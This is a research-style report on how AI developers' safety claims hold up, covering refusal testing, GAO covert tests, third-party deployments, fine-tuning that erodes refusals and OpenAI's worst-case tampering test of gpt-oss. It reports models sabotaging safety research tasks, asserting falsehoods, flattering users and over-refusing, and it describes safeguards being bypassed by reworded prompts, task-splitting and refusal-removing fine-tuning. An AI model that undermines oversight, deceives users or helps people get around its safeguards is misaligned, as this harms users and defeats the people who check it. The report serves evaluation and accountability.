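Counting Meta, this failure appears in work by four developers. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of weak testing because the public information did not allow a systematic analysis, so they do not show how often it happens. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and OpenAI had acknowledged in the o3 report that its evaluations gave only a lower bound on what the model could do.

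By September 2026 developers had stopped making some of the claims he disputed. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and accepted that they could help people make known biological weapons. High scores no longer conflict with conclusions like these, but the argument for release then depends more on the safeguards. Anthropic still says that its models fall short on novel weapons, and readers still need to know why the results support that judgement.

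Developers can also word a claim about refusals more broadly than their evidence supports. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) treated sentences in system cards as specifications and looked for counterexamples. They found 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An outsider could test 29 of them by sending the model prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or test procedures that outsiders could not repeat. SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, contained suitable prompts for 17 of the 29. For nine of those 17, a failure to refuse would count as evidence against the claim.

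The researchers took 97 prompts from the benchmark and used software to reword them, for instance by replacing words with synonyms, changing "I" to "a person" or naming a different ethnic group. They gave both models 1,836 variants. Each model had refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but answered the variant. Three researchers checked all 312 and confirmed 19, which contradicted six of the nine claims.

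Those 19 cases come from almost 3,700 responses, a rate of about 0.5%. They refute a claim that a model always refuses but are consistent with a claim that it nearly always does. The developer could correct the first claim by adding a rate and naming the requests it had tested. The requests were reworded without using the models' answers, so the rate is weak evidence of how the models would respond to someone who adapts each request to the last refusal.

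At least one of the six contradictions depends on a broad reading of the card. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 abstained on some questions in a bias benchmark that it had enough information to answer, and that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues found that the model refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another, and they counted this as contradicting Anthropic's statement. The model did this in all five runs, so the inconsistency is real, but in context the statement seems to be about the benchmark abstentions.

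Outside testers can also overstate their findings. If the researchers had relied on the automated graders, they would have reported about 16 times as many failures as they could confirm.

### Bad results beneath a reassuring summary

Simula found its clearest example of misleading presentation in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The UK's AI Safety Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula explains as working against attempts to test its behaviour. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also less effective at blocking prompt injections, and the model handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but Simula judged that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

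The sevenfold increase is a comparison between models, so it does not show how common the behaviour is. Whether a headline is too reassuring also depends on the reader. The weaker resistance to prompt injection might hardly matter to someone who uses the model to edit text, but it could determine whether a company lets an agent read email from strangers.

Simula identified this problem clearly in one document. It found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the pattern was industry-wide, a broad conclusion to draw from two models. Anthropic was more open in its September card for Opus 5.5 about at least one set of results, the mixed scores in ordinary conversations.

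Simula also criticised a safeguard in Fable 5 that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. A hidden restriction can mislead both testers and customers, because they cannot tell a restricted model from one that is bad at the task. The safeguard applied to work on developing frontier language models, and Anthropic revised its description two days after publication. The new version sent such requests to an Opus model and, according to the card's change log, no longer differed in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards.

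### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots without relying on their documentation. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes the tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used platforms according to usage statistics. GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties or a physical attack on the electrical grid.

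Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Their safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got past them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to GAO, the platforms combined existing information into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

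GAO ran one scenario on each platform and did not reveal which platform produced which plan, so its results cannot be used to rank the companies or estimate an attack success rate. The results are evidence against any unqualified claim that these products refuse to help plan violence. A developer's claim that its new model resists misuse better than the last one could still be true. The results also provide little evidence about the developers' claims on biological and cyber thresholds, because neither scenario involved a biological weapon or hacking.

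GAO's result contrasts with the 0.5% that Moshood and colleagues confirmed, although the two teams used different requests. Moshood's team used software that reworded each prompt in advance, whereas GAO's staff could keep trying after a refusal. GAO's kind of test is more relevant to a customer worried about a determined attacker, and the rewording test to one worried about ordinary users who happen to phrase a request unusually.

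Officials from the four companies generally told GAO that they would continue to improve the safety of their platforms.

### Reasons for withholding evidence

Developers can have good reasons for leaving evidence out, and Reed and colleagues suggest several that may have applied in 2025. A sample question about biological weapons could reveal something dangerous, and questions on the public internet can end up in later models' training data, which spoils the test. A full account of how testers drew out a model's abilities might help attackers or have commercial value. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on AI research for a competitive reason too.

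A developer can often publish part of the evidence safely. For example, OpenAI released one question from a 2024 study of biological threats with the name of the pathogen removed. A developer could also show the full method to an independent evaluator, who would then confirm publicly that the work followed good practice. STREAM gives credit for details that a developer withholds on security grounds if a third party vouches for them. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, but Staufer and colleagues found little information about who chooses and pays evaluators.

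Security does not explain every omission. Other researchers had already published the expert scores missing from the Gemini report, and telling readers what result would have changed a decision would give an attacker very little. Reed and colleagues see a practical difficulty in specifying such results, because companies often weigh many kinds of evidence together and may not know in advance how they will combine them. They suggest that developers publish examples of results that would raise their estimate of the risk, without committing to act on them. Stein-Perlman thinks explaining the results should be easy, but accepts that testing models more thoroughly would cost more.

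Khuu and colleagues are also concerned that, while secrecy can protect a test from misuse, it can stop outsiders from noticing if someone has gamed it. They compare the situation to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cheated on emissions tests, but offer no evidence that OpenAI did anything similar.

Companies that disclose more expose themselves to more criticism. Simula could criticise Anthropic over the UK institute's findings because Anthropic had included them in its card. Moshood and colleagues found claims about self-harm and bias to test in Anthropic's card, while all the claims they identified in OpenAI's card were about harmful or violent content. Reed and colleagues left out companies that had published too little, so the study contained no criticism of them.

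Counting the faults that auditors find is therefore a poor way to rank developers. Disclosure scores, such as those in the transparency index or *Audit Cards*, partly correct for this because developers score lower when they disclose less. In *Audit Cards*, the reports from Mistral and for DeepSeek R1 had the lowest average, 0.22 out of 2. If a hospital is choosing between a model with many published weaknesses and one with almost no documentation, it knows what to test in the first and has no grounds for assuming that the second is safer.

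## Claims when another company builds the product

A hospital that chooses a well-documented model still has to work out which published results apply to its chatbot. Suppose a firm builds that chatbot on the API without changing the model's weights. The model keeps its knowledge and learned habits, but the firm has to replace much of what surrounded it in the developer's own app. The table compares a Claude model in claude.ai with the same model in such a product.

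| What may change | In Anthropic's app | In another company's product | Claims that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System instructions** | Anthropic writes them | The builder writes them | Behaviour |
| **Filters** | Anthropic's classifiers run, and another Claude model takes over after a block | Who runs them depends on the route; the builder decides what follows a block | Safeguard |
| **Age checks** | Users must be 18 or over | The builder sets the limit, under Anthropic's terms | Behaviour towards children, and risk |
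| **Logging and retention** | Anthropic stores traffic | Anthropic, a cloud company or the customer stores it, or nobody does | Safeguard claims about slow or repeated misuse |
| **Account enforcement** | Anthropic can suspend a person | Anthropic can suspend the builder, which has to deal with its own users | Safeguard and risk |
| **Retrieval sources** | Web search and whatever the user connects | The builder's documents and databases | Behaviour, especially accuracy, and risk |

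Capability claims depend least on these changes, except where a specialist database supplies knowledge that the model lacked in the tests.

### What the developer's instructions contribute

Anthropic ran many of its behaviour tests on Fable 5.1 twice, once through the API with no system instructions and once on claude.ai with a near-final version of the app's instructions. It left its production filters and monitoring off both times, so the instructions probably explain most of the difference in results.

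| Test | API, no instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| **Single harmful requests handled harmlessly** | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| **Self-harm conversations handled appropriately** | 60% | 94% |
| **Child-safety conversations handled appropriately** | 84% | 100% |
| **Election conversations handled appropriately** | 90% | 88% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 0% | 0.34% |

Without the instructions, the model failed about 11 times as often on single harmful requests. The self-harm test was small, with margins of error of 14 and 7 percentage points, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The instructions made no clear difference on elections, so a builder can't apply the same correction to every subject.

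Models can also rank differently in the two setups. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 through the API and worse on claude.ai. A builder who used no instructions and replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 would have seen failures on these prompts rise from 3.06% to 5.33%, while the rate on claude.ai stayed at about 0.5%. A claim that Fable 5.1 was as safe as Fable 5 would therefore have been accurate for claude.ai but not for the builder's product.

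Anthropic graded these answers strictly. In one case, the model refused to name an injection dose but then explained how to make injecting safer. Many of the answers that failed discouraged drug use, so the 5.33% does not measure how often the model gave dangerous answers.

Most builders write some instructions, so neither column describes a typical product. Anthropic publishes the claude.ai instructions, and a builder can copy the safety passages. Shortly before launch, Anthropic added language to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is. Another passage directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline instead of one that has closed. A company writing instructions from scratch could easily miss details this specific.

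A builder's instructions can also make the model behave worse than it does without any instructions. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. A product can therefore perform worse than the API column shows.

Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults, but a tutoring company may build a product for children on the same model. The examples Anthropic gives from its child-safety tests concern abuse, grooming and child marriage. Even a score of 100% on those subjects is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a lonely 12-year-old who wanted to talk every night.

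### One set of weights, two levels of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show most clearly why a safeguard claim cannot be about a model's weights alone. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, though Anthropic's test environment lacked some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Fable 5.1, the classifiers fired consistently and the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

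That conclusion describes the weights together with the classifiers. If it described the weights alone, it would also have to be true of Mythos 5.1, where it is plainly false.

The classifiers work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps determine whether to block the exchange. A builder that only sends requests and receives answers has no access to the activations, so it could not rebuild the first stage and has to rely on whoever runs the model.

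Outside testers at Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 over about 74 hours without getting a complete working attack from it alone. In four sessions they did get one by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. Still, the failure to get a complete attack applies only to Fable 5.1 by itself, and a builder's product may routinely divide a task among several models.

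Anthropic's reasons for releasing the models follow the same division. In November it said it could offer Fable 5.2 to everyone because of the model's cyber and biology safeguards. Organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. A third arrangement was already in place in September. Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests patches for people to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every Claude Enterprise customer. Those customers have not necessarily passed the vetting for direct access, so the case for the product's safety presumably rests on how little it lets them do with the model.

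Safeguards also affect harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The blog attributes the gap to cyber safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that chose Fable 5.1 based on Mythos 5.1's score would get a somewhat less capable product.

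The builder also affects what happens after a block. In its own apps, Anthropic automatically switches the conversation to another Claude model. On the API, this is off until the builder configures it. Unless the builder does so, its software receives the web's standard success code and a note that the model stopped because of a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Software that checks only for error codes could treat this as a finished answer and show a patient a blank screen. The problem extends beyond the Fable models, since Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among those with such classifiers.

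If Fable 5.1 refuses a request, a builder can also have its software resend the request to a different company's model. Claims about Fable 5.1's safeguards would still be accurate, but they would not apply to the answer the user received.

### Monitoring and enforcement at one remove

Anthropic counts offline monitoring among its production safeguards. Such monitoring requires stored traffic and someone with permission to read it. Customers on Amazon Bedrock choose a retention mode, and AWS's *Data retention* describes one in which AWS stores no requests or responses and shares none with the model's developer. AWS did not change the retention rules for Claude models released before Fable 5.

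Fable 5.1 normally requires a mode in which AWS keeps the traffic for human review. However, customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention for internal purposes until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of Amazon's announcement. The scheme keeps safety data in storage the customer controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic introduced it after customers objected to the company's June retention rule.

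Two Bedrock customers can run the same model with the same real-time filters, even though AWS staff may review only the first customer's traffic. A claim about how often the filters block a harmful request could hold for both customers, but a claim that reviewers will notice someone assembling an attack over several weeks could hold only for the first, unless the second reviews its own traffic.

Enforcement through a reseller works well for a whole model. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS reported on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access because of the US export-control order. InfoQ also advised customers who had turned on account-wide data sharing to restore the old setting themselves.

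Stopping one person is harder when another company builds the product. Suppose Anthropic bans somebody from claude.ai for repeatedly asking about weapons, and that person signs up for a builder's product. Their requests now reach Anthropic through the builder's account, where they might be 100 of the million sent that month, or 0.01%. A filter may catch each request, but Anthropic can link them to one person only if the builder passes on some kind of user identifier. Otherwise, the builder has to watch for the pattern.

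### "The same system card applies"

Ask Sage sells access to many companies' models, including on infrastructure approved for US government use. Its page *Model System Cards*, compiled in July 2026, links to the developers' safety documents. Ask Sage tells customers there that hosting doesn't change the model, and that "the same system card applies" on the government-approved infrastructure because it uses the same weights.

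This is right about much of a model card. A developer's measurements of the bare model's ability to write attacks or answer biology questions should carry over to the same weights on another company's servers. So should the model's knowledge cutoff and the results of behaviour tests run without instructions or filters, provided the host runs the model in the same way. Ask Sage also answers government buyers' reasonable worry that they might be getting a lesser model.

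The statement does not hold for anything in a card that depends on the developer's service. Someone reading a Claude card might take the 94% result for self-harm conversations as a fact about the model, but the result was 60% without the instructions from claude.ai. Results for filters apply only if the host runs the same filters with the same settings, and results for monitoring apply only if someone is doing the monitoring. Government approval of a cloud service mainly concerns the security of its data, so it does not establish that these safeguards are in place.

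Ask Sage's argument from "the same weights" does not cover all the cards it links to. It found no formal card for xAI's Grok 4.20 (Reasoning), so it links to the Grok 4.1 card as the closest available. It labels the substitution clearly, but these are different models, so the argument does not apply. Smaller models such as GPT-5 Mini share the card of the larger model in their family, which Ask Sage calls "the correct artifact, not a gap". That card is the right document to link, but a particular claim in it covers the smaller model only if OpenAI tested that model or explained why the larger model's result carries over.

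### A test of election answers

In January 2024 about 50 experts, including election officials and researchers, tested five models on common voting questions, using developer interfaces instead of the public chatbots. They rated half the answers inaccurate. The organisers acknowledged in *AI doesn't have all the answers*, published in the Las Vegas Sun, that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots, but pointed out that other AI services are built on them. Such a test is better evidence about products other companies build on a model than about the developer's own app, although those companies' instructions and sources could make the answers more or less accurate.

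Suppose a developer responded to a test like this by saying that some of its app's safeguards were inactive on the API. This would be plausible in principle, since an app can add instructions, a web search or a link to an official voting site. The testers could check by putting the same questions to the app, which should do clearly better if missing safeguards had caused most of the errors. Even if the developer were right, a company building a voter-information service on the API would still have a problem, because it would also start without those safeguards.

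The election results in Anthropic's September card measure misuse, so they provide little evidence about whether a model gives voters correct information. Anthropic used 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. Through the API, the model handled 99.67% of the harmful prompts safely and refused none of the harmless ones. A model that refuses to write fake calls about polling places could get a perfect score even if it gives voters the wrong registration deadline.

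Accuracy on questions about voting procedures depends heavily on retrieval. Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, so information about a deadline changed in August has to come from a search or from documents the builder supplies. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of six models, notes that voting procedures vary by state and often by county, and can change between elections. Earlier ISD research showed that hostile groups can influence chatbots on subjects with few authoritative sources. A builder's product could well be more accurate than the developer's own app if it uses current pages from county election offices, but it might be less accurate if it uses an unfiltered web search.

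### What builders have to add, and who checks

Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4 states that large language models, including Llama 4, are not designed to be deployed in isolation, and that developers should deploy them within a larger system with additional guardrails "as required". A company that puts Llama 4 behind a chat window without any additional guardrails is therefore using it in a way that Meta's safety claims were not meant to cover. Meta leaves developers to judge which guardrails their product requires.

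Anthropic requires builders to take some safety measures and only recommends others. Its Usage Policy requires business customers whose products serve minors to adopt additional safeguards, and it also sets requirements for high-risk uses. For users in distress, Anthropic only encourages API developers to add protections comparable to those in claude.ai. It gives similar advice on child safety, where it found that the model's weaker behaviour occurred mainly on the API. Builders can ignore this advice without breaking a rule, even though these are two of the subjects on which the instructions made the most difference. OpenAI's health terms, by contrast, require accuracy testing.

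Some conditions are enforced automatically. Bedrock rejects a request if the customer's retention setting conflicts with what the model requires, so nobody has to inspect the customer's paperwork. Anthropic's classifiers likewise run on Fable 5.1's API traffic even if the builder hasn't considered the risk of biological weapons. Before giving applicants access to Mythos, Anthropic checks who they are and what they plan to do, but this check doesn't cover how well their finished products work.

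Nothing similar happens automatically when a builder leaves out a helpline, skips its accuracy tests or lets children past an age limit. The developer may learn of these failures from a complaint or an investigation, after people have used the product. Outside auditors could check sooner, but Neumann and Singh argue that current audits mostly examine either the model alone or the finished application as a black box. They compare an AI product to a blended soup. An auditor can taste that something is wrong without being able to tell which ingredient, or combination of ingredients, is responsible.

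Developers could check some of this themselves. Anthropic receives a builder's system instructions with every request to its API, so it could scan them for missing self-harm guidance and warn the builder. Customers using Fable 5.1 on Bedrock don't have to share their traffic with Anthropic, so AWS would have to run the scan there.

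## Claims after fine-tuning and open release

A company that fine-tunes a model changes its weights, so even the developer's tests of the bare model may no longer apply to the company's product. Most companies fine-tune for ordinary reasons. A hospital might train a model on its own discharge summaries so that the answers match how its doctors write. The fine-tuned model may then refuse fewer harmful requests, even though the summaries contained nothing harmful.

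### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safety training. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that a few training examples push the weights in a direction that undoes the safety training. If that were the main cause, a developer could find those examples and remove them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable damage from the harmless examples that conflicted most with safety training, those that conflicted least and a random selection.

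Guo and colleagues propose a different explanation. A model learns about dangerous subjects during its initial training. Safety training leaves that knowledge in place but adds a route from a harmful request to a refusal. The last layers of the network largely determine whether the model takes that route. Refusals also depend on an unusually narrow part of the model. In the researchers' starting model, about 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusals to weight changes lay along single directions, compared with 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity in part of the last layer had risen 11.2 times for refusals but only 1.2 times for science questions.

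The researchers also looked at how the model chooses the first word of its answer. Let *r* be the highest score it gives to any word on a list of typical refusal words, and *c* the highest score for a word that begins a compliant answer. The margin is

*m* = *r* − *c*

and the model leans towards refusing when *m* is positive. Suppose *r* is 12 and *c* is 9, so the margin is 3. If fine-tuning leaves *r* at 12 but raises *c* to 14, the margin falls to −2 and the model complies, although its refusal signal is as strong as before. Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in their fine-tuned model. It also explains why they could restore refusals with a few safety examples, and why starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase could halve the attack success rate without any change to the weights.

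In the worst case tested, 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a hospital that checked only answer quality could easily miss the loss of refusals. Training a small add-on instead of all the weights reduced the early damage, but protected the model less as the data grew.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects, with ordinary harmless data doing comparatively modest damage to three models. It also found that some datasets used in earlier work contained examples that moderation software flags. Harmless data did far more damage when it taught a model to answer requests it would at first have refused. Guo and colleagues did much of their detailed analysis on a model they had aligned themselves, and its refusals may have been more fragile than a commercial model's.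 The two studies give a builder good reason to retest refusals after any fine-tuning, but no reliable estimate of how many the model will lose.

### How much safety fine-tuned models lose

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurements, covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds used harmless data, and seven were deliberate attacks. For each pairing of model and tampering method, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the result that made the model most harmful without losing more than 10% of its score on a knowledge test. Without that limit, some of the altered models would have complied with almost any request but been too damaged to help an attacker. One model's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers ignored the limit.

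The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 0.85 across the deliberate attacks and 0.35 across the two kinds of harmless training. The 0.35 comes from the worst settings they found, so a typical hospital would probably get a lower score. Tampering also contributed little to some high scores. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone altered it and at most 0.90 afterwards.

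All 21 models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger models did not seem better protected. In a separate preliminary test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93. The score is based on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is, so confident but wrong instructions could still score highly. The results are therefore strong evidence about refusals but weaker evidence about how much the answers would help an attacker.

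*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compares two small instruction-trained models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 12 versions that other people had fine-tuned and published. The table shows six of the 12, with differences in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that the fine-tuned version did worse than the original.

| Published version | Original model | Safety on harmful requests | Willingness to answer harmless requests |
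|---|---|---|---|
| **Aegis-SFT-DPO** | Llama | −14.16 | −0.77 |
| **code-instruct** | Llama | −3.05 | +12.59 |
| **Abliterated** | Llama | −1.92 | −1.96 |
| **Vikhr-Instruct** | Llama | +6.19 | −0.54 |
| **Sushi-Coder** | Qwen | −13.45 | −9.01 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B-FC** | Qwen | +18.47 | −29.65 |

The Llama versions lost 4.9 points of safety on average. That average counts Meta's base model, from before instruction training, as a fine-tuned version. Without the base model, the loss is about 3.1 points. The Qwen versions gained 0.7 points on average, mostly because of Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which also refused many more harmless requests. A builder who looked only at its safety score could miss those refusals and think the model was well-behaved.

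A model's name was a poor guide to its score. The "abliterated" version, so called because its refusals were deliberately removed, scored only 1.92 points below the original. The removal may have worked badly, or the original may have refused too rarely for the tests to show much difference.

These averages do not describe a randomly chosen version. Han and Takahashi started with about 2,700 tagged versions of four models on Hugging Face, filtered them and favoured those with good documentation. They then chose a varied set by hand, deliberately including some unsafe models. They acknowledge that this biases the sample towards publicly documented models. If people who document their work test it more carefully, the typical version would be worse than the ones in the sample.

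### Fine-tuning services and open weights

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen a customer's examples before training, test the altered model before anyone uses it and withdraw it later. Screening alone is weak protection, because harmless examples can still make a model less safe and, as Hossain and colleagues note, attackers can write harmful ones that moderation software misses. Retesting is better because it measures how the altered model behaves, whatever caused the change. A provider could extend a claim about refusals to its customers' models by stating which tests each model must pass. The hospital would still need to test its own product with the questions its patients ask.

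When others fine-tune an open-weight model, the developer sees neither the fine-tuning data nor the altered model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

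Concordia AI and Z.AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can publish corrected weights, but they help only the people who switch to them. People also publish altered copies. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have had further training specifically to disable their safeguards, so someone who wants such a model may not need to train one.

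Open weights also have safety benefits. A hospital can keep one version of a model for as long as it likes, without a provider changing it, and can fine-tune the model to resist attacks it has seen. Hossain and colleagues could run their tests because they had the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI wrote its claims about gpt-oss knowing that it would lose control of the model. It explained in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it had called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems.

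The card's main claim is that gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its abilities. It then trained one copy to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges.

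The biology results were mixed when compared with people.

| Biology test | Human comparison | OpenAI's fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding errors in published laboratory protocols** | Median expert, 42% | Below |
| **Finding errors in unpublished protocols** | Strong expert (80th percentile), 36.4% | Below |
| **Hands-on laboratory knowledge** | Strong expert, 63%; experts' consensus answers, 80% | Between the two |
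| **Solving problems in virology experiments** | Average human score, 40% | Above |
| **Long answers about stages of creating a biological threat** | Approximate expert score, 20% | Above |

OpenAI gave weight to the protocol tests, where the model fell short, and noted that a text-only model is less useful in a laboratory. It also compared the biology copy with o3, one of its closed models, which did better on most of the tests. The argument is that the altered gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below "High". Stein-Perlman had objected that OpenAI did not explain how o3's strong scores fitted its conclusion about novices. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, the comparison gives little support to the claim about gpt-oss.

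The hacking results were clearer. Neither the original model nor the altered copy completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Extra training made little difference, partly because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly.

The test supports a capability claim better than ordinary testing of the released model would, because OpenAI had already removed the refusals itself. An attacker who removes them therefore does not disprove the claim. The claim can reasonably extend to gpt-oss-20b, which is smaller and less capable. But the card's results on refusals and jailbreaks, where gpt-oss performed about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini, apply only to the model as released.

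### What the test assumes about attackers

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars, who could not train a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. This is a demanding test for claims about criminals or small groups. It does not cover a government that can train its own model, although such a government would gain less from gpt-oss. The harder case is an attacker with enough money for much more training than OpenAI tried, but not enough to build a comparable model.

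Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker might get further by continuing the model's initial training with the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Better scaffolds, specialist software or combinations of several models might also help. On the hacking tests, the team trained the model on examples of successful solutions and had it choose among several possible next steps, but neither method improved the results by more than four percentage points.

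METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method as outsiders. They read an early draft, received details that OpenAI had not published and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent. It did not adopt a recommendation to use a stronger scaffold across all the tests, because it expected little improvement. SecureBio also ran its own biology tests, on which the altered model scored about as well as o3 on average.

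### How the gpt-oss claims age

People may be able to do more with published weights over time, even though the weights stay the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including giving a model more computing power while it answers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. Making that many attempts might expose an attacker on a live network but would be practical for someone searching public code offline, and it gets cheaper as the price of computing falls. A result from August 2025 is therefore only moderate evidence about what a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss at the end of 2026.

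OpenAI also claimed that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. This claim gets easier to defend as other open models improve, because gpt-oss then makes less difference. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 came out during OpenAI's assessment, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, so it probably underestimated their capabilities, which strengthens this claim.

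Comparing each release with the best existing open model can hide a gradual increase in danger. If ten successive releases each score three points higher than the best open model before them, each developer can call its contribution small, although together they have raised the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

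### What other open releases report

Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the most downloaded language or multimodal model that each of ten organisations released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing its model under tampering. Six organisations mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Developers may have done such work without reporting it, and later releases may be better.

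One of the ten was GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, whose report mentioned none of the safeguards the survey looked for. By November 2026, Z.AI had co-written the framework with Concordia AI. The framework recommends stricter triggers for open models because their developers cannot rely on controls after release. Z.AI's stated policy has therefore changed, but evidence that it follows the new policy would have to come from its next releases.

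Model cards for open-weight models are common but often uninformative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

| What the developer provided | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| **A model card of any kind** | 99.6% |
| **An explicit licence** | 85.0% |
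| **Safety-specific fields** | 75.2% |
| **A policy on acceptable use** | 21.2% |

Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of many model cards contained warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone had tested the model or when its protections failed. Such warnings apply to almost every language model, so they give a hospital nothing to check. More popular models were no better documented. The cards also rarely disclosed in a standard way which other models had supplied training examples or feedback, although a model can inherit behaviors from them. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" to fill these gaps.

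### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Some developers try to make a safety claim survive release by leaving dangerous material out of the initial training data. If the model never learned how to grow a pathogen, an attacker who removes its refusals still has to teach it. Casper and colleagues describe 2025 work by Kyle O'Brien and others in which filtering substantially reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and the reduction withstood thousands of steps of further training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

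OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and cut the data from several other biology sources by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss performed similarly in biology to o4-mini, which was trained without that cut, so halving the data appeared to have made little difference. This result is not evidence against more thorough filtering. Casper and colleagues suggest that removing a whole scientific field from the training data works better than removing a narrow topic, and that filtering does little to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably.

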